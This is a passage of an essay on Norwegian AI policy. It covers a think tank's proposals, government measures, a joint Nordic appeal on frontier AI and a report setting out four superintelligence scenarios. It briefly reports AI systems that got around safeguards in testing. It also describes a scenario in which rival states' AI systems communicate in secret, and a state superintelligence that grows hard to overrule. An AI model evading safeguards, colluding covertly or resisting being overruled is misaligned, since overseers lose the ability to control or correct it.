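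Under the second rule, machine learning must promote the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, which cover areas such as poverty, health and climate. Sterri thought this solved the problems above. The shipping company and the hospital pass, and the advertising agency probably fails. But if there is only enough electricity for one of the two that pass, the rule doesn't settle which should get it. It also gives companies no reason to comply when the goals conflict with profit, and if compliance is voluntary, conscientious companies bear most of the cost.

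Sterri called the third rule "NTP", after Nasjonal transportplan, Norway's national transport plan. Under it, officials would rank projects by their benefit to society and stop those with little benefit. The hospital would probably come first and the advertising agency last. Officials could also stop projects that carried a serious risk to society. But they would have to define social benefit and estimate it for every project. Sterri expected this to delay useful technology and encourage companies to lobby the officials.

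His fourth rule, a carbon tax, leaves most of these judgements to the market. At 1,000 kroner a tonne, each customer would pay 100,000 kroner a year. The agency would carry on only if its clients valued the pictures enough to cover the tax, and no official would have to judge the pictures' worth. The government would need to set the right tax and measure emissions, which is feasible because data centres already meter their electricity.

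Sterri concluded that a carbon tax should be the basis of policy but would not be enough. What people will pay is an imperfect measure of benefit, because the rich can bid more than the poor, and animals and nature cannot bid. An advertising agency, for example, may outbid a hospital whose patients are poor. Companies also care less about the distant future than society should. He therefore wanted subsidies, innovation prizes and advance promises to buy useful products, as governments have done with vaccines. He also called for "massive" redistribution of wealth or, failing that, state funding of AI.

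He made one exception, which bears on existential risk. He said there were separate reasons to control the most powerful models, and that the transport-plan approach might be useful for them. That makes sense, because a tax suits harm that grows with each tonne emitted and that a polluter can pay for. No company could pay for a catastrophe that killed everyone, so a government would have to decide beforehand whether to allow the project. Sterri's own objection about information would be most serious here, because officials would have to judge systems that even their developers find hard to predict.

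### What the think tank asked for in 2023

That difficulty is the starting point of *Innspill til ny nasjonal digitaliseringsstrategi*, Senter for langsiktig politikk's submission of 30 November 2023 on the government's new digitalisation strategy. The submission lists no authors, and Sterri's name appears only in an endnote, which cites his blog post on the "transition paradox" as a source on the economic upheaval AI may cause. There is no firm basis for attributing the proposals to him personally.

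The think tank argued that developers understand the training process well but the resulting models poorly. Recent progress had come mainly from more data and computing power, with little new knowledge of how the models work. Larger models also gained new kinds of ability, so people's understanding fell further behind what they could build. Some of these abilities may seem to appear suddenly only because of how tests are scored. If a test gives credit only when every step is right, steady improvement can look like a sudden jump. But the argument does not depend on sudden jumps, because developers who cannot explain why a model behaves well in familiar situations have little assurance about how it will behave in unfamiliar ones.

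The submission divided the dangers into misuse, accidents and structural problems. Criminals or hostile states might use AI for cyberattacks, biological weapons or surveillance. AI systems in power grids or nuclear forces might behave in ways nobody intended. AI might also discriminate, weaken trust in democracy or drive states and companies into a race. The think tank expected all these dangers to grow as AI became more powerful, and cited the extinction statement when it warned of very serious consequences for humanity.

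Many of its proposals concerned expertise in government. It recommended that the digitalisation agency, Digdir, become an AI hub for the public sector, and that the data protection authority get a wider mandate and more expertise if it was to supervise algorithms. It called for a register of risky AI systems and of accidents that AI may have caused, with public investigation of serious accidents. These investigations could also help with accident leveraging, by establishing that AI was to blame.

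The think tank asked for stronger cyber defences and an official inquiry (NOU) into what AI means for national security. It wanted the government to direct its billion kroner for AI research towards safety and understanding the models, and to turn a new cryptography centre into an innovation centre for sensitive technologies. It cited researchers who thought at least a third of AI research budgets should go to safe and ethical AI.

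The legal proposals would make developers liable for some accidents and misuse even without proof of negligence. The think tank also wanted the committee reviewing Norwegian law and the EU's AI Act to have enough resources. It asked the government to consider dividing responsibility more precisely along the supply chain and requiring AI providers to check who their customers are. To speed AI up, it asked for researchers and developers to get easier access to health data, and for the government to consider a market in which people control their data and are paid for its use.

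In foreign policy, the submission proposed that Norway appoint a global AI ambassador, set up an AI unit in the foreign ministry and prepare a clear position on AI safety before a UN summit in 2024. It listed ideas for international bodies, including a joint research centre like CERN and an inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency, but did not propose a pause or ban. It described most uses of AI as low-risk. A submission on digitalisation was an unlikely place to propose a worldwide ban, so the omission is weak evidence about whether anyone at the think tank already favoured one.

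### What Norway has done since

Norway now has something like the AI hub in KI Norge, a national AI body. *Hvem skal styre KI?* (Haraldsen, 2026) identified Hans Christian Holte as its director. The government has proposed 45.1 million kroner for it in 2027, according to Ruud (2026), in *Hva skal KI Norge kunne vise til om tre år, Micaelsen?* Ruud could see what the money would pay for but found it harder to see what it should improve. The 2023 submission contains one possible answer, that the hub should make public services better and easier to use.

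In November 2026 the government also took a step towards the security inquiry. A press release from the digitalisation ministry, *Skal vurdere konsekvensen av KI for grunnleggende sikkerhetsinteresser* (Digitaliserings- og forvaltningsdepartementet, 2026), announced a fast-working expert group on AI and Norway's basic security interests. The group has eight members and a deadline of 1 March 2027, according to *Norway Weighs AI Threats* (Teige, 2026). Olav Lysne, a professor at OsloMet, leads it. In *Biovåpen og løpsk KI under lupen* ("Bioweapons and runaway AI under scrutiny"), Jørgenrud (2026) wrote that the government was taking the most extreme scenarios seriously.

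Less than four months is a short time for such a broad subject, but the group's advice should be useful immediately, because the government will draw on it for a revised security strategy and a new AI strategy. The current AI strategy is older than ChatGPT. It dates from 2020, as Jørgenrud (2026) noted in *Norges KI-strategi er fra 2020. Nå skal den skrives på nytt*.

Norway took a clear international position on 21 September 2026, two years after the UN summit. Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, issued a joint appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They warned of serious risks and pointed to capable systems that had got around safeguards during testing. According to the Finnish president's announcement, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), 22 leaders from 20 countries supported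 the appeal.

Morten Goodwin, a professor of AI at the University of Agder, said the appeal had no real power, as Eriksen (2026) reported in *Hard kritikk mot Støres KI-opprop*. Two weeks later he welcomed Norway's initiative on international control of AI, according to Urke (2026) in *Norge vil bidra til KI-kontroll*. By then, the Norwegian government was already asking experts how to follow up the appeal. Goodwin's two reactions are compatible because, although an appeal binds nobody, governments that want a treaty have to start by finding others that want one.

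It is less clear what happened to the request about research money. Forskningsrådet (2023), the Research Council of Norway, planned to invite applications in February 2024 and award grants that summer. Its advisory group wrote in *1. notat fra rådgivende ekspertgruppe for KI-satsingen* that the billion could solve only a limited amount on its own but could set a direction for other research. It is uncertain how much of the money went to safety and what happened to most of the legal and data proposals. There is also no good evidence that the submission caused any of the measures Norway did take, and the AI incidents of 2026 gave the government separate reasons to act.

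### The Ten AI Commandments

In 2026 the think tank, by then called Langsikt, commissioned 15 experts to write Ten AI Commandments, a list of principles modelled on the Ten Oil Commandments of 1971, which set out how Norway should manage its new petroleum wealth. ANE's account does not name the experts, so Sterri's only known link to the text is his job at the think tank.

Eirik Mofoss, Langsikt's managing director, told ANE that Norway had managed its oil fairly well because politicians reached broad agreement early. He also thought that detailed rules for AI would soon be out of date, but that principles could still guide decisions as the technology changed. The comparison with oil supports early agreement, but Norway has less power over AI. Companies needed the state's permission to extract oil from under the Norwegian seabed, whereas the foreign companies that build the leading AI models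 can do so without Norway. The state's bargaining power comes from what it controls, such as electricity, public data and government purchasing.

Several of the commandments concern those assets. The state should protect the whole chain from power production to the people who use AI, and make models trained on Norwegian data available to everyone in the country. It should share valuable datasets and find an economic model that returns some of their value to society. The experts also wanted a more active foreign policy, leading research groups, a competitive AI industry and better public services. Taxes, welfare and ownership should change so that the benefits of AI reach everyone. People should learn about AI from an early age, and the technology should support human judgement without replacing it.

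The summary mentions neither extinction nor a ban. Mofoss's advice to unions also differs sharply from the strategy in *Automation and Its Discontents*. He said that resistance alone would not work, and wanted unions and employers to influence how workplaces introduce AI, share the gains and support people who lose their jobs. Sterri and Skjelbred consider opposing some of that support so that workers will revolt. One can support cooperation as Norwegian policy and revolt as a global strategy, but a union would find it hard to follow both.

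### Four Norwegian futures with superintelligence

Langsikt's principles leave open who would control the most powerful systems. The Norwegian Board of Technology and the national human rights institution made this the central question of a joint report (Teknologirådet og NIM, 2025). They described four scenarios for 2030, all of which assume that AI has improved itself into superintelligence during a race led by the United States and China.

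| Who has control | Norway in 2030 | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | Buys foreign services that shorten hospital queues | Norwegian courts cannot hold the systems' owners to account |
| States | Uses part of its oil fund to build its own superintelligence | Surveillance, and a government too strong for parliament and courts to check |
| Global institutions | Sends an AI ambassador and tries to mediate | Great powers set the terms, and rights vary by region |
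| Nobody | Has laws that it cannot enforce | Disorder, crime and the collapse of the state's authority |

The scenarios are thought experiments, and the report does not claim that superintelligence will arrive by 2030. It cites a survey in which AI researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at most kinds of task by 2047. But it also relies on an estimate by the evaluator METR that the length of tasks AI can complete was doubling every seven months. In November 2026, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. That makes 2030 a more reasonable date to plan for than it was when the report appeared.

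The AI commandments are best suited to preventing the scenario of company control. Mofoss warned that cheap foreign models create dependence, and in this scenario Norway comes to rely on systems whose owners explain little and make no promises. National ownership also has dangers in the second scenario, where a Norwegian superintelligence improves welfare and emergency planning but becomes increasingly hard for people to overrule, even with a new supervisory authority and an ethics council. The commandments, at least in ANE's summary, contain little about limiting the state's own use of AI. Mofoss had more modest systems in mind than a superintelligence, since he thought it unrealistic for a single Nordic country to compete with the leading laboratories.

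Human rights fare best under global control, and the two institutions concluded that international cooperation was becoming more important. The commandment on foreign policy and the 2023 request for an ambassador also support such cooperation. But in the scenario, diplomacy succeeds only after American and Chinese intelligence services discover that their systems have been communicating in secret. The two governments then agree to slow development and partly roll back the most advanced models. Norway's mediation depends on this discovery, which resembles the accident that Cappelen and colleagues hope could lead to a ban.

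None of the four futures ends in extinction. The report discusses that possibility in its opening chapter, but mistakenly attributes the wording of the extinction statement to the pause letter. It also mentions an October 2025 statement, with more than 70,000 signatures, that calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The scenarios are mainly about how superintelligence would affect people's rights and who could be held accountable for it. For Sterri and Skjelbred, the first question is whether anyone could control such a system at all. If nobody could, a company or government that believed it was in charge might be wrong, and the first three futures could turn into something worse than the fourth.
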